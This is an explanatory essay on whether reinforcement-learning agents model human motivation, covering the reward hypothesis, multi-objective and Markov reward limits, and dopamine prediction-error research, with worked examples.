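# Are reinforcement-learning agents a good model of human motivation, and what follows for the goals of artificial agents?

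## What is a reinforcement-learning agent, and what would it mean for a person to be one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher scores. Nobody shows it the right answer, whereas in supervised learning a system learns from examples that people have already labelled. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to make programs play backgammon and Go and to control robots. Psychology inspired many of the core algorithms, which imitate the way animals learn, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since used these algorithms as models of animals and people.

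One difficulty with treating a person as a reinforcement-learning (RL) agent is that an RL agent has a single objective, to collect reward, while a person seems to have many, such as food, sleep, friends, keeping a promise and the welfare of a child.

### The learning loop

Suppose a woman has just moved to a new town and has to get to work every morning. She owns a bicycle, but it has a flat tyre. A reinforcement-learning agent in her place would start each morning in some situation, or "state", such as the tyre being flat or sound. It would choose an action, either patching the tyre and riding or taking the bus. It would then receive a reward for the journey, which is always a single number (a "scalar"). The next morning it would face a new state, which would depend partly on what it had done, and it would choose again.

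The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward. Here it is minus the number of minutes spent, so faster trips score higher. The bus takes 30 minutes and scores −30. Patching the tyre takes 25 minutes and the ride takes another 15, so the bicycle scores −40 on the first morning and −15 on every later one. If only the first morning counts, the bus scores higher.

But the agent's objective is the return, the total reward over time, with later reward usually counted for less:

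Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onwards, the Rs are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count for more. Any γ below 1 also keeps an endless sum finite, because a constant reward of r forever adds up to r/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, taking the bus every day has a return of −300, while patching the tyre and then cycling has a return of −40 + 0.9 × (−150), or −175, so the agent patches the tyre. The two options tie at γ = 0.4, and below that the agent takes the bus every day.

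An agent new to the town does not know these figures. It has a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation (or the probability of each action), and it has value estimates, which are learned predictions of the return that will follow from a situation or an action if it keeps to that policy. One common way to improve an estimate is to compare it with what happened one step later:

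V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and α is a small fraction that sets how fast the agent learns. The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose the agent initially values the situation "tyre sound" at −200, which means it expects 20-minute rides. If the ride takes 15 minutes, the error is −15 + 0.9 × (−200) + 200 = +5, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to −199.5. After enough rides, the estimate settles near the true value of −150. The agent must also occasionally try an option that looks worse than its best one, or it will never discover the short cut along the canal.

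Two details of this set-up matter when the agent is a person. First, the agent chooses almost entirely by value rather than immediate reward, which is why someone will spend 25 unpleasant minutes with a tyre lever. Values are predictions of reward, though, so without reward there would be no values. Second, researchers by convention treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the computation of reward, even when that happens inside an animal's own body. On this model, then, the commuter can change her route but cannot simply decide to find long journeys rewarding.

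### From one number to one goal

In 2004, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the further claim that the model covers every goal a person or machine might have. His reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as an attempt to maximize the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a later session on rewards, decision-making and moral cognition in which Sutton discussed the hypothesis with the philosopher Julia Haas.

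The reward hypothesis doesn't specify whose goals it is about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) separates two cases. In one, the goals belong to the agent, which could work out the reward from its own observations. In the other, the goals belong to a designer, who sends the agent a reward in order to get something done. A person fits the first case better because nobody designed her. The only candidate for a designer is evolution, which has no preferences to pass on. The paper works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis itself.

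Many researchers still treat the reward hypothesis as a starting point. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the field's dogmas, but concede that it is hardly a dogma because its original purpose was to organise thinking about goals, as the expected utility hypothesis had done in economics. That is a more modest aim than describing how anyone's mind works.

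Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further in *Reward is Enough*, proposing as a thought experiment that intelligence and its component abilities serve the maximising of reward by an agent in its environment. Their example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to cache them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels about where the caches are. Pursuing one goal in a rich enough world therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. They extend this to people, and write of "a singular goal of maximising that animal or agent's reward".

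Their case rests partly on explanation. A theory that gives each ability its own goal can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs but not why it does so, whereas a theory with one goal can explain that the animal does it to avoid being eaten. Their other support is the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Earlier work on Go had separate goals for recognising shapes, local tactics and endgames. AlphaGo's designers gave it the single goal of winning, and it became strong in all three. This is decent evidence about how to build a Go program but weak evidence about people, because life, unlike Go, doesn't come with a score, and because the squirrel's single reward, based on hunger, was assumed rather than measured.

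One thesis is about goals and the other is about abilities. Bowling and colleagues connect them by pointing out that if every goal is a matter of maximising reward, and if intelligence is (in the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition) the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning amounts to solving AI. Together, the theses give a picture of the mind in which an agent has one thing to maximise and pursues everything else as a means to it.

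Philosophers call a goal terminal if it is wanted for its own sake, and instrumental if it is wanted only as a means to something else. The commuter's goal of having a sound tyre is instrumental. Her estimate of its value consists entirely of rewards still to come, and would collapse if her employer let her work from home. If all but one of an agent's goals are instrumental, the remaining one is a supergoal, an overriding goal from which all the others derive their worth.

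The word "supergoal" goes back to early writing on AI safety. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for a benevolent machine, used it for the top of the machine's goal system. A system that *Creating Friendly AI* calls "cleanly causal" has only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is just a belief that one event will lead to another, and being desirable is the same thing as "leads-to-supergoal-ness". Friendliness, meaning roughly benevolence towards people, was to be the only supergoal. The machine would value even its own improvement only because it predicted that a better machine would do more good.

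Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same word in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), a paper about machines that far outstrip human abilities. One risk he described was that the makers of such a machine might fail to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy", for instance because they build it to serve only a chosen few. By *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom 2012), he was using the term "final goal", and he argued that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence.

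The supergoal in these texts, however, is a state of the world, such as people being well, rather than reward. Yudkowsky expected a machine to steer towards good outcomes by reasoning about them, without needing anything like pleasure or pain. He did not offer the design as a description of human beings, and part of his purpose was to analyse how AI and human psychology were likely to differ. He also used the plural "supergoals" in his definition, so having exactly one was a choice he made for a Friendly AI, not something that follows from having goals.

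A person whose reward is a single number may still have more than one terminal goal. Suppose the commuter minds the fare as well as the time, and scores each journey as minus the minutes it takes, minus four times the fare in pounds. She may have two terminal goals that are trade-off-able, meaning that saving enough money makes up for losing time. Or she may want only one thing, to which saving time and saving money are both means. An observer could not tell which from the number alone.

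### Three claims about people

Someone who calls people RL agents might mean any of three things. The learning claim is that people learn what to do from reward, through something like the loop above. The structure claim is that all of a person's goals reduce to one number, which determines every choice between them. The target claim is that reward is what people want, and that food, company and finished work are ways of getting it.

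Applied to people, Sutton's hypothesis is a structure claim, and *Reward is Enough* adds an account of why abilities arise. Neither amounts to the target claim that people aim at reward, because both are about how behaviour "can be understood" or "thought of", and such a description can fit an animal that doesn't have the aim it describes. For example, a squirrel that wants nuts may act exactly as it would if its aim were to minimise hunger.

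The learning claim can be true of a person when the other two are false, as with a father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby. In the first weeks he discovers that rocking quiets the baby and singing does not, and his relief at the quiet makes rocking a habit. So he learns from reward. But when the baby and his elder daughter call out at the same moment, he may have no settled ranking of the two calls. He may still have none if one becomes slightly more urgent, though that would be enough to break a tie. He would also be appalled by the offer of a drug that gave him the same relief while the baby went on crying, because he wants the baby to be comforted.

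Only the structure claim is true of a second version of this man. He gets up because the midwife told him to, and he would keep following her instructions exactly whether the nights went well or badly, so he learns nothing from reward. Yet his choices fit a single scale very closely. He will give up an hour of sleep to spare the baby ten minutes of crying, and that rate stays the same when work, money and his own health are also at stake. An economist could write down his reward function and use it to predict his choices. He also refuses the drug, because his scale includes the baby's comfort and his own rest but no signal in his head.

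A case in which only the target claim is true has to be more contrived. A father might get up at night only for the sake of two feelings, relief when the crying stops and pride at being the parent who copes. He would gladly take the drug. He gets up because an aunt once told him that night feeds bring these feelings, and he still believes her although they seldom come, so experience of reward did not teach him to do it. The structure claim is false of him because he has no rate of exchange between relief and pride. In the strict sense, reward is a single number, so anyone who says that people want only reward is already saying that their goals reduce to one number. The target claim can therefore be true by itself only if there are several kinds of reward.

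Each claim needs different evidence. We can test the learning claim by observing how behaviour changes after a reward arrives or fails to arrive. Testing the structure claim means checking whether a single scale fits a person's choices across many trade-offs. Testing the target claim requires cases like the drug, where the reward is separated from whatever normally produces it. The same applies to machines, except that the learning claim is true by construction for an artificial agent trained on a numerical reward. That doesn't settle what goals the agent ends up with, and some alignment researchers argue that reward can shape an agent without ever becoming its goal.

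## Can many goals be expressed as one number?

People have many goals, but that alone doesn't refute the structure claim. The commuter who counts each pound of fare as four minutes combines two goals, saving time and saving money, into one number. A 30-minute journey for £2 scores −38, and she will pay up to 25p to save a minute.

The name for combining scores on several goals into one number is scalarisation, and its simplest form is the weighted sum:

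R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Each Rᵢ is the reward for one goal, and the weight wᵢ sets how much a unit of that reward counts. Because the return is a sum of rewards, it can also be written as w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₖGₖ, where each Gᵢ is the total for one goal. An ordinary RL agent can therefore pursue any number of goals that can be traded off against each other, by receiving their weighted sum as its reward at each step.

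Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton relied on this in *Reward is Enough*, where they wrote that a scalar signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Sutton was blunter after a 2015 talk on reinforcement learning with several objectives. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that he told the speakers "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

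The number means little on its own. If every reward in the commuter's life doubled, she would make the same choices. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward of 7 as notation that gets its meaning from the ranking of ways of behaving it helps to produce.

### Three ways of living

Suppose someone can live in one of three ways, and we score each whole life for food and for safety. Life A scores (10, 0), life B scores (0, 10) and life C scores (4, 4). If a weighted sum puts weight w on food and 1 − w on safety, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4 whatever w is. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so A or B always scores at least 5, and C never scores highest.

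C is still a reasonable choice. Neither A nor B beats it on both goals, and someone who cares about whichever goal is worse off would choose it, because its lower score is 4, while A and B each have a lower score of 0. If C had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have favoured it. But on a graph with food along one axis and safety along the other, C at (4, 4) falls short of the straight line from A to B. The options that no other option beats on every goal form what economists call the Pareto front, and a weighted sum cannot pick an option that sits in a dent in that front, as C does. This is the technical core of the objection to *Reward is Enough* in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

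Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of (5, 5), which beats C on both goals and so complicates the case for C.

| | Average food and safety | Equally weighted sum | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each life's smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

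Someone who cares about the averages should toss the coin, but someone with one life to live should not, because she will end up either starving or in danger. So the argument for C depends on caring about how each life turns out.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a case with the same structure, in which the final score is the product of two totals. One policy averages 50% more than the other on both objectives, but its product is zero in every run. They prefer the other policy when gains don't carry over between runs, as with patients who each have only one course of treatment. The two ways of averaging can lead to different choices only with scores like "the smaller total" or "the product". With a weighted sum, they lead to the same choice (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective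 Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

A third way is to score each moment separately. If someone eats well only on Mondays and is safe only on Tuesdays, the lower of her two scores is zero every day, even if her totals are excellent. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this method for combinations that are bad at the moment they occur, such as being drunk while driving, which sobriety on other days doesn't make up for. Whether the method suits food and safety depends on how long a person can wait for each.

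### Paying for balance one step at a time

An RL agent receives its reward step by step, and the goal "maximise the smaller total" is hard to divide into rewards for each step. Suppose a woman can earn one unit of food or one unit of safety each day, and her score at the end of the month is the smaller of her two totals. If she has 3 units of food and 1 of safety, she should work on safety today, but if the totals are reversed, she should work on food, even if everything else about her situation is identical.

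A reward that depends only on the present situation and action, which researchers call a Markov reward, can't produce this behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For any such reward, some fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation collects as much reward as any policy can. If all mornings count as the same situation, the fixed rules are to work on food every day or on safety every day, and both end the month with a score of zero.

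The remedy is to make the running totals part of the situation. Write F for the food total and S for the safety total. The reward for a day can then be the rise in the smaller one:

Rₜ₊₁ = min(Fₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁) − min(Fₜ, Sₜ)

Going from (3, 1) to (3, 2) earns a reward of 1, and going from (3, 1) to (4, 1) earns no reward. If she starts with nothing and doesn't discount future rewards, the daily rewards add up to the smaller total at the end of the month. An alternative is to give the whole score as a single reward on the last day, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that such a sparse signal slows learning. They also question why an agent that has to track the separate totals anyway should learn only from their combination.

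Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal depends on a policy's average totals for several separate rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the goal's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of those rewards also does. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the smaller average, giving one goal strict priority over another, pursuing one goal once another has reached a threshold, and counting how many thresholds a policy meets. Their standard is strict, because the reward has to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. Some Markov reward can always make one chosen fixed rule come out best. But they argue that the ranking of the other policies matters too, because learners in complex environments seldom reach the best one.

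### What one number requires

Bowling and colleagues' five conditions apply to preferences over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four of the conditions come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. All five are conditions on goals, so a person's goals may meet them even if her actual choices do not.

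**Completeness** requires that, of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They may judge an apple and a banana equally good, but they must reach some verdict. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball without being greater in some respect, such as mass or length. They suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable in this way, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. A woman choosing between living near her ageing parents and working for a relief agency abroad may also find neither option better. Yet a slightly higher salary may not decide the matter, as it would if she thought the two equal.

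Abel and colleagues conclude that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values. But completeness alone rules out only incomparable values. Someone could rank every walk against every breakfast and still have no common unit for measuring both, because a common unit requires the other conditions to hold as well.

**Transitivity** requires that if a person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. A commuter might break this condition if she takes the faster of two routes when the fares differ by less than 50p, and otherwise the cheaper. Suppose her routes take 30 minutes for £2.00, 28 minutes for £2.40 and 26 minutes for £2.80. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third, so her preferences form a cycle. Bowling and colleagues hold that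 no coherent goal can be cyclical, and I expect most people in her position would agree once they noticed the cycle.

**Independence** requires that if the person prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers "an apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "a banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted. A goal of fairness seems to break this condition. Suppose a father has one ticket to a match and two children who want it equally. He doesn't mind which of them gets it, but he would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence implies that if he doesn't mind which child gets the ticket, the coin toss is no better than handing it over.

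The person who cares about the two averages also breaks independence. She values A and B at 0 each, so she should value a coin toss between them at 0 too, but she values it at 5. The person who cares about how each life turns out satisfies independence. She can assign each life the smaller of its two totals and value a lottery at the average of those numbers. She can therefore choose C by maximizing a single number after all, though that number is not a weighted sum.

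**Continuity** requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities violate this condition. For example, a mother may hold that no gain of any other kind could justify even the smallest added risk to her son's life. Then no lottery with any chance of his death, however small, is as good to her as an ordinary day.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that goals meeting the other three conditions, but not continuity, can be represented by a list of numbers. We compare two options by the first number and look at the second only if the first is tied, much as a dictionary orders words. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to sequences of decisions. When one outcome is infinitely bad and continuity holds among the rest, two numbers are enough. The first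 tracks the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second tracks everything else.

A weighted sum can only imitate such a priority with a large penalty. If the son's death costs a million points, his mother will accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of it for anything worth more than one point. A large enough penalty leads to the right choices when the possible differences in risk are few and known, and Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single number may be enough in a fixed, known environment. They also concede that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon. If the mother really held her priority, for example, she could never drive her son to a birthday party when staying at home was even slightly safer.

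A constraint is a more common form of goal, and it can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a father wants to earn as much as he can, provided that he misses no more than one bedtime a week on average. An office job pays £500 a week and means missing one bedtime, a night shift pays £900 and means missing two, and a job from home pays £400 and means missing none. He prefers the office to the night shift, which breaks his rule. Now suppose he tosses a coin every week to choose between one of these jobs and working from home. Office and home average £450 and half a missed bedtime, while night shift and home average £650 and one missed bedtime. Both mixtures satisfy his rule, so he prefers the second because it pays more. This reversal violates independence. Continuity also fails, because he ranks the office above home and home above the night shift, but ranks every mixture of office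 and night shift below home, since even a slight chance of the night shift breaks his rule.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their account does not cover constrained goals. Strict priorities break only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a discounting assumption, an agent with strict priorities still has a best fixed rule that works from every starting point. A constrained agent, by contrast, may have to randomise, as this father does.

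**Time.** Together the four conditions yield a number u for each whole history. To pay that number out in instalments, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same event in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but may not otherwise alter it. The utility of a history then breaks up step by step:

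u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first event, h is what follows, r(t) is the reward for that event, and γ(t) is a discount that may vary between events. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward and discount of this kind represent them.

A preference for taking turns violates the condition about time. Suppose a woman spends each Saturday with one of her two daughters. Considering a single Saturday, she doesn't mind which. But after a Saturday with the elder, she wants to spend the next one with the younger, and vice versa. A shrinking factor can't produce this preference, because the difference in value between the two futures was zero.

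### A list of rewards instead of one

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, analyses a problem much like the daughters'. An agent faces two situations and has the same two actions in each. The acceptable policies take different actions in the two situations, and the unacceptable ones take the same action in both. No scalar Markov reward can make both acceptable policies best without making the unacceptable ones best too. If both acceptable policies are best, the two actions must be equally good in each situation, so taking the same action in both is just as good.

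Two rewards, each with a minimum total, can separate policies that mix two actions from policies that always take the same one. Suppose two situations alternate and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Action 1 gives rewards of (0, 0), action 2 gives (1, −1), and a policy is acceptable if its totals are at least 2 and −8. Always taking action 2 gives (10, −10), which misses the second minimum, and always taking action 1 gives (0, 0), which misses the first. The two mixed policies, which take action 2 in only one of the situations, give about (5.3, −5.3) and (4.7, −4.7), so both are acceptable. Because the second reward is the negative of the first, the two minimums require a policy to take action 2 often enough but not too often. Miura proves that lists of rewards with minimums can always separate acceptable from unacceptable fixed policies, provided that no acceptable policy leads to the same pattern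 of situations and actions as an unacceptable one.

This supports the wider objection of Vamplew and colleagues, who hold that intelligent agents, natural and artificial, need a separate reward for each objective. They argue that a scalar is a list with one entry, so Sutton's theory is a special case of theirs. A list also keeps information that a sum loses. With the fare weighted by 4, a journey that scores −38 may take 30 minutes and cost £2, or take 18 minutes and cost £5. If a pay cut makes the commuter raise that weight to 10, the scores become −50 and −68. She can switch to the cheaper route the same morning if she remembers minutes and pounds separately, but she would have to relearn both routes if she remembered only the old totals.

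I think the argument about information is stronger, though it applies more to learning than to choice. The commuter who keeps two records still has to take one route, and a single set of weights may decide which one on any given morning. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that their preferred agents receive the list and then turn it into a single number internally. So for goals like "maximise the smaller total", the two camps disagree about where to compute the single number. They disagree more deeply about strict priorities, which a single number can't represent in general.

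### Adding to the description of the situation

Defenders of scalar reward can answer many of these cases by describing the situation more fully. If the description includes running totals, a scalar reward can account for the person who chooses C. If it includes which daughter the mother saw last Saturday, a reward for seeing the other one next is an ordinary Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues likewise attribute Miura's two-situation problem to an incomplete description of the situation. That problem comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which also provides efficient algorithms that determine whether any Markov reward expresses a given task and construct one if it exists.

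Caution about risk can be handled similarly. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can reproduce the usual formulas for risk aversion across all possible histories, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on what one has already won. An agent can take its winnings so far into account if they are included in its situation. Abel and Ho mention recent work on agents that keep such a running total and can represent goals like keeping it within a certain range.

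The father with the ticket no longer breaks independence if the description of each outcome includes how the ticket was awarded. He can then value "she got the ticket after a fair toss" more highly than "she got the ticket because I said so". Goals about what a person could do are harder to capture. A parent may want always to be able to reach the school within half an hour, though she hardly ever has to go. Skalse and Abate show that for any given environment some ordinary reward captures such a goal, but that no single reward does so in every environment. They regard this as a serious failure, because someone would have to list by hand all the places from which the school is within reach. It seems less serious for a person who knows her town, because she can work out whether she is within reach and treat the answer as part of her situation.

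Adding detail to the description doesn't help with two kinds of goal. An absolute priority remains absolute however much is added. If the woman choosing between her parents and the relief agency has no ranking of the two lives, a fuller description gives her more to compare but no rate at which to trade one thing for another. Because of these limits, Abel and colleagues recommend being aware of what reward excludes and staying open to other ways of expressing goals, but they don't recommend giving up reward.

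Richer descriptions also have drawbacks. With unlimited memory, the first four conditions are enough, because the reward for each event can be the change it makes to the utility of the whole history so far. But Bowling and colleagues observe that an agent with limited powers may be unable to compute such a reward. Keeping two running totals is easy, but someone whose goal is to repay every kindness has to remember everyone who has ever helped her. And if an observer may add any detail after the fact, a single number can fit any behaviour, because the observer can assign a reward of 1 to each thing the person did, in the exact circumstances in which she did it, and 0 to everything else. A psychologist who wants to test the structure claim therefore has to specify in advance which features of the situation count.

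## Does the brain learn from a single reward signal?

Most of the evidence that animals learn through something like this loop concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger released by a small group of cells deep in the brain. These cells have branches that reach much of the forebrain, especially the striatum, a region that helps select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys with the learning rule for V(s), and argues that the cells' firing follows the reward prediction error, the quantity in that rule's square brackets.

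### Surprise juice, expected juice and missing juice

In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1, and ignore discounting because the wait is short. The rule then gives these errors:

| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | no light | 1 − 0 = +1 |
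| Light predicts juice, and juice arrives | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Light predicts juice, and no juice arrives | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The cells behaved the same way. Before training, they fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer had any effect. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened at that moment to cause the drop, so it must reflect a prediction that included the time of the juice. In a related experiment, the burst at the juice came back when the juice arrived half a second early or late.

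The learning rule also explains why the burst moves from the juice to the light. If we treat the wait between them as a single step and change the estimate by half of each error, the error at the juice on the first trial is +1, so the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is +0.5 at both the light and the juice. On the third, it is +0.75 at the light and +0.25 at the juice. The burst doesn't move back beyond the light because the monkey can't predict when the light will come.

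The same rule explains an older finding called blocking. If a light always precedes food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, although food follows it every time. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to drive learning about the sound.

Schultz and colleagues also argued that the signal is a single number. Between 55% and 80% of the cells showed each response, and they responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Many brain regions send input to these cells, which broadcast their output widely. But they noted that an animal that learns only that something was better than expected, and not what it was, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They therefore suggested that other parts of the brain identify the reward while dopamine cells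 supply the teaching signal.

### Switching the cells on

Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. To test that, experimenters use optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a flash through an optical fibre switches them on. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) reports that imitating the natural burst, which lasts about 200 milliseconds, was enough to reinforce an action in mice.

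*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) showed that mice will also learn to press a lever for this stimulation alone. The mice changed their rate of pressing when the number of presses required changed. Unlike pressing for food, pressing for stimulation didn't decline when they were full. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys used eye movements to choose between two cues for the same drink. One cue also predicted stimulation, and the monkeys came to prefer it.

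### Different cells, one reward

There is less support for the claim that all dopamine cells send the same signal. The neuroscientist Ben Engelhard and his colleagues recorded from 303 of these cells in 20 mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor while towers appeared on either side. At the end, it got water if it turned towards the side that had more towers. During the run, some cells responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it faced, and others to towers on one side. But at the end, most cells responded in a similar way to whether water came.

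According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Engelhard took these confusing results to Nathaniel Daw, who builds computational models at Princeton and advised him to fit them to the prediction-error account. That work led to a model in which each cell reports a share of the error, based on one feature of the situation:

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Here δᵢ (delta) is the error that cell i signals, Vᵢ is the part of the value estimate that comes from that cell's feature, and N is the number of cells. The cells' errors add up to the original error, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

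Suppose there are only two cells, one for towers and one for position, and ignore discounting. Near the end of the corridor, the towers contribute 0.5 to the expected reward and the position contributes 0.3. If water worth 1 arrives, each cell receives half of that reward, so the tower cell signals 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the position cell signals 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. If no water arrives, they signal −0.5 and −0.3. Both signals are therefore 0.5 higher with water than without it. But earlier in the run, a new tower that raises the expected reward excites only the tower cell.

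The recordings support this model over the simpler idea that some dopamine cells just detect towers. The tower cells responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was already ahead, which make a correct turn more likely, than to towers on the other side, which make it less likely. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in mice that also fit the model, though these signals might come from a midbrain visual area instead of the striatum. The model fits cells in more distant regions less well, and some of those cells differ in their overall sensitivity to reward and punishment.

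Variety among dopamine cells therefore doesn't show that the brain has many rewards. In the feature-specific model, every cell receives the same reward r, and the cells differ only in which part of the prediction they carry. Evidence for several rewards would have to come from cells whose errors are based on different rewards, such as some that signal errors for food and others that signal errors for fluid.

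The cells' similar responses to water don't show that the brain would score food, safety and company on the same scale either, because water was the only reward in the corridor. The similar responses to apple and juice in monkeys are better evidence of a common scale, but both are things to eat or drink. Even if there were a common scale, each value on it could be a weighted sum of several rewards.

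### Errors about things other than reward

Some dopamine signals seem unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a cluster of tones, and go left or right for a reward depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral (lower) part of the striatum followed reward prediction errors. Dopamine in the tail, at the back of the striatum, rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and responded very little to reward.

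They propose that the tail carries an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a low sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2, turning left produces an error of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After many left turns, the strength might be 0.9 and the error only 0.1. Consistent with this proposal, the signal in the tail shrank over training and was smaller when a mouse had just made the same turn in response to the same sound. The signal grew when white noise replaced the familiar sound, although the movement was familiar. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

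When experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that response. The stimulation had no such effect when the experimenters paired it with an outcome. Mice without the dopamine cells that supply this region learned the task more slowly, and their best performance was lower.

The action error can build habits without reward, but it can't find good ones by itself, because it strengthens wrong turns as readily as right ones. In the model that Greenstreet and colleagues propose, reward first makes the correct turn common, and repetition then makes it stable. The commuter who turns left at the canal every weekday might therefore turn left on a Saturday, when she meant to go to the market. The action error doesn't give her a second goal, since it doesn't rank outcomes, but it does mean that she learns from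 more than reward.

Dopamine may also help animals learn which events follow which. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats during a task called sensory preconditioning. A rat first learns that one neutral cue follows another, and later that the second cue leads to reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward.

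*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three earlier experiments that stimulated rats' dopamine cells during learning. The rats associated the preceding cues with the particular events that followed, but the stimulation didn't make the cues valuable. The simple learning loop stores only how good a situation is, whereas these rats seem to have learned what would happen next. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine bursts simply add value to whatever came before them, but dopamine could still be a broader kind of teaching signal.

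### Does dopamine teach, or does it adjust effort?

A more radical challenge is that dopamine cells may not drive learning at all. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) fixed mice's heads in place and used force sensors to measure movements too slight to see easily. They found separate groups of dopamine cells tuned to pushing forwards and pushing backwards. Differences in force and licking accounted for the patterns of dopamine activity that researchers usually attribute to prediction errors, including the effects of a reward's size, probability and omission. When the experimenters stimulated or suppressed the cells, the mice's movements changed immediately, but their learning was unaffected. Bakhurin and colleagues conclude that dopamine adjusts the vigour of behaviour, such as how soon and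 how forcefully an animal acts.

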